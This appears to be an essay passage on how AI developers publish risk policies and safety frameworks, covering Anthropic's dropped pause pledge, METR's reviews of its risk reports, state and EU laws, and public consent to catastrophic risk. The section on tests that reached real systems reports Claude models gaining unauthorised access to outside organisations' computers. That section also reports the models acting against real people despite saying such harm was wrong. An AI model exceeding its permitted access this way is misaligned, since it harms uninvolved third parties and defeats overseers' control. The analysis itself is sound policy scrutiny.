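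In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen asked Dutch participants to imagine that an algorithm had led officials to refuse a visa or to suspect someone of welfare fraud. He varied whether outsiders could inspect the algorithm and whether the decision came with an explanation. Explanations increased trust more than access did, though the results were not consistent across the two cases. This evidence suggests that releasing source code would do little to reassure the public, even if it helped experts find mistakes.

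These participants were judging imaginary decisions. René Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) studied 103 students on an online course whose own grades were at stake. Other students marked their essays, and an algorithm adjusted the marks for bias. Some students saw only their final grade, others also read an explanation of the adjustment, and a third group saw the original marks as well. Students who got the grade they expected trusted the system about equally in all three groups. Those who did worse than expected trusted it less if they saw only their grade or if they saw the original marks along with the explanation, but not if they read the explanation without the original marks.

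This is a small study of grades, and a family that has lost someone to policy P would react very differently from a disappointed student. But if the pattern holds more widely, a company that wants people to accept its policy has a reason to publish a short, reassuring explanation and leave out the figures residents would need to check it.

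## Published risk policies of AI developers

The largest AI developers already publish much more than a short, reassuring explanation. Their behaviour specifications set out how a model should treat people in ordinary use, and their safety frameworks set out how the company will handle the risk of a catastrophe. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, also published a *Risk Report* (2026) with more than sixty pages on a single danger, misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its makers didn't intend.

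### How a chatbot should weigh people's interests

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. Under the December 2025 version, a model must not make itself an "enforcer of laws or morality", for instance by whistleblowing. If it finds signs of fraud in a user's accounts, it can decline to help, but it shouldn't contact the police on its own initiative. This protects users from mistaken reports, though the victims of a real fraud would presumably prefer that the model report it.

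In the January 2026 version of its specification, which it calls a constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and to choose the best response across all of them. Claude should refuse some tasks even if only "one in a thousand (or one in a million)" users could do harm with them. It should carry out others even if most of the people asking intend harm, because those people could do little damage.

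Suppose a million people ask how a certain toxin works, and one of them could use the answer to kill a thousand people. Refusing denies the other 999,999 an answer to protect a thousand strangers who may never have used a chatbot. A rule for such cases is a decision policy in the same sense as the car's, and publishing it lets users choose another product and lets critics argue about the threshold. But a specification records what the company is aiming for in training, whereas the exchange rates in *Utility Engineering* are measurements of what models do.

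### Anthropic drops its pause

A safety framework states which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what protections each level of ability requires. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability.

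On 24 February 2026, after several smaller revisions, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a complete rewrite that dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. According to GovAI, the company's main reason was a collective action problem. The risk of catastrophe depends on what every leading developer does, and if the most careful one stops alone, it falls behind and the least careful ones set the pace. *Time* magazine reported that Anthropic would still delay development if it thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

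Anthropic now mainly promises to publish roadmaps with detailed safety goals, and risk reports that it says will quantify risk across all its deployed models (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, reached by July, includes rules for redacting the reports and for external review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an external review and must approve the reviewers. In April the company also clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, which would be true even if it published nothing.

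Anthropic's August risk report bases its case about misalignment on eight claims. Among them are that the company's models are "unlikely" to have strong abilities they conceal, and that severe, pervasive, undiscovered misalignment is "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks its precautions would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Readers can follow and dispute this argument, but it is harder to check than a table of road deaths.

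### The critics

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Some of them concluded that no developer's safety commitments are worth anything. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to the policy for a different reason. She thinks Anthropic has always worried too much about distant catastrophes and too little about the harm its current products do, such as ordinary chatbot errors.

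The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised a broader attack on Anthropic, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. The signatories said that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They called it "not a safe AI company" and said it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports the organisers' charges that Anthropic sells investors the self-improvement it warns about, dropped its commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken safety bills. The signatories included safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible. By 24 November they numbered more than 1,000, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*.

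Anthropic's critics have a strong point about self-improvement. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writing in September that self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". The institute compares this with the company's statement that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Anthropic's lobbying record is more mixed, since the company publicly endorsed California's disclosure law in 2025, before the law passed.

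Anthropic published the February change with its reasons and a log of earlier versions, and newspapers covered it the same week, so "quietly" seems an unfair description. But this openness doesn't answer the complaint. Someone who promises to drive a friend to the hospital on Friday can't cancel the promise by announcing on Thursday that they've changed their mind, however good the announcement is. Anthropic could fairly reply that it always described the policy as something it would revise, but that also means the public should never have treated the pause as a firm promise. The company has now issued nine versions in three years, five of them in 2026.

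### Whether to believe the risk report

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

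That reasoning is much less reassuring than the conclusion. A car that can't go faster than walking pace is fairly safe whatever its decision policy, but with a bigger engine its safety would depend on that policy.

The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that the company left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So even a careful reader of the public version would have been too confident in the monitoring. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions.

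For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had wide access to Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In November, Anthropic used its right to redact most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and list the important evidence it had to leave out.

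A published threshold is also open to interpretation. In their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's evaluators agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, basing this on what it expected from future models.

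In an earlier review, METR (2026) similarly agreed with the February report's section on automated research that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". To its credit, the company has let outsiders publish these criticisms. So far, the reviewers have supported its conclusions about the overall level of risk much more than the evidence it gave for them.

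Anthropic has also disclosed failures to do what it was supposed to do. In 2024 the lapses it reported were small, such as finishing a round of tests three days late. In the August 2026 report it disclosed a larger one. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off for eleven months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors. It is much better for the public to know this than not to, but during those eleven months, anyone judging the company by its published safeguards would have had an inaccurate picture of its practice.

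### Tests that reached real systems

The models' behaviour can also depart from policy. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. In separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, a model called Claude Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations.

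Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. No company would publish those tendencies as its policy. When the institute replayed its scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. It often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful, so its answers about its values were a poor guide to what it did during a task.

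These tests ran without the cyber safeguards that protect ordinary users, so they don't show how often a released product would behave this way. Still, a behaviour specification is supposed to describe the model's own priorities, which shouldn't depend on such safeguards.

The victims also had no warning. Anthropic notified them all, but only afterwards. It didn't find one January 2026 break-in until August because its first search had missed the relevant records. Nobody could have learned from the constitution in the meantime that their own server was at risk. Other developers have had incidents too. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) discusses one involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, along with patterns across the industry.

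### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now turn parts of this voluntary disclosure into a duty, at least for the largest developers.

| | Status in December 2026 | What the developer must publish | Deadline for reporting serious incidents to officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
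| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, with a start date of 1 January 2027 | Much the same | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce the risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. Companies may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but must explain the redactions as far as they can.

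This makes published promises more reliable, because breaking one can lead to a fine. But California's law doesn't set a maximum level of risk, so a company could comply by publishing a framework that accepted a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year and then following it. The fines also give companies a reason to promise less. New York's legislature originally voted to ban developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

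The European code is voluntary, though signing it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories have to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and hold back a model that exceeds it. They give the full documents to the European Commission's AI Office, so officials see more than the public does.

The American rules could still change. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft of a federal bill from Anthropic that would have overridden much state law. Mowshowitz thought it was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and wasn't sure it would be better than passing no bill.

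Complying with these rules doesn't shield a developer from claims by injured people. The duties in California's SB 53 add to those under other laws and don't limit existing remedies. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety statute as evidence that a product was reasonably safe, but a jury can reject that evidence. Plaintiffs could also use a framework, like any written trade-off, as evidence against the developer.

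The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in June 2025, would have given developers conditional immunity when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer used their product for a client. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish the model's specification and a description of its abilities and limits. This comes close to writing into law the claim that disclosure makes harms legitimate. A patient could have lost her case against the developer because it had published a document she had never heard of, although she could still have sued her doctor.

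### Nobody can opt out

A person who distrusts chatbots can avoid using them, and a patient may be able to ask for a human doctor. The cyclist in the invented town could move away, though with great difficulty, and patients near a PAMPer helicopter could have worn a bracelet to opt out. There is no similar way to avoid a catastrophe. If an AI system helps somebody start a pandemic, the disease will infect people who have never owned a computer. Someone who reads a developer's risk report and finds the risk unacceptable can write a letter or protest, but she will be just as exposed to it.

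People who carry on with their lives after a developer publishes its risk policy can't be said to have accepted the risk, because they have nowhere to go to escape it. Hume's passenger, who was carried aboard a ship asleep, could refuse the captain's authority only by jumping into the sea and drowning, and people exposed to this risk don't have even that way out.

The size of the risk makes the public's lack of consent more serious. The Future of Life Institute quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, as saying that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is above 10 per cent. This is his personal estimate for AI in general, and he considers current models low-risk. But it is more than ten times the limit that Resnik proposed for medical volunteers, who consent in writing.

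Developers have three serious replies that don't rely on anyone's consent. The first is that the expected benefits are worth the risk. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August report includes a section on the benefits of its work at the frontier. Suppose a developer publishes a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that its models will cause a disaster that kills 100 million people, and expects the same models to save 50,000 lives a year through better medicine. The disaster accounts for 10,000 expected deaths a year, so on average the models save five times as many people as they kill. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the disaster accounts for 100,000 expected deaths a year, and the models do more harm than good.

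The town could eventually have checked the car company's forecast by counting deaths, but nobody can check Anthropic's by waiting for disasters, so METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods are very important. The policy may also put people at risk who gain little from it, such as a farmer with no access to the new medicines. It could therefore fail the test of benefit to each person even if it does very well in total.

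The second reply is that governments can accept the risk on their citizens' behalf. A legislature that examined the evidence and voted to allow a certain level of risk would give a developer authority that the developer can't give itself. California and New York require large developers to publish their plans, but the states don't approve those plans. The European Commission has more power, because it can restrict a dangerous model or order a company to withdraw it. But a pandemic or a runaway AI system would also harm people in Kenya and Peru, who can't vote in California, New York or the European Union. Governments handle a similar problem with nuclear power near borders partly by treaty, but they have no such treaty on catastrophic risks from AI.

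The third reply, which is behind the February change, is that if an open and careful developer withdraws, it leaves AI development to companies that are neither. Suppose the chance of catastrophe over the next decade is 10 per cent with the careful developer at the front and 12 per cent without it. Staying in then protects everyone, including people who object to it, and a pause would be a harmful gesture. This is a strong argument if the real numbers are anything like these.

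The argument's weak point is its assumption that the careful developer doesn't affect how fast the others go. If its presence makes rivals hurry, the risk with it in the race might be 13 per cent, and leaving would be safer. Every company can also believe that it is more careful than its rivals, so the argument could keep all of them racing when each would prefer that everybody slowed down. *The MisAnthropic Statement* evidently treats Anthropic as a cause of the race. Amodei's public calls to slow down are consistent with the company's view that only a joint slowdown would work.

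To judge who is right, outsiders would need to know how quickly Anthropic is advancing and how much of its progress competitors could copy. Anthropic withheld much of this information from METR's readers because it was worried about helping those competitors. Competition is also its reason for continuing to build AI, and the public would need some of the withheld information to decide whether it should.
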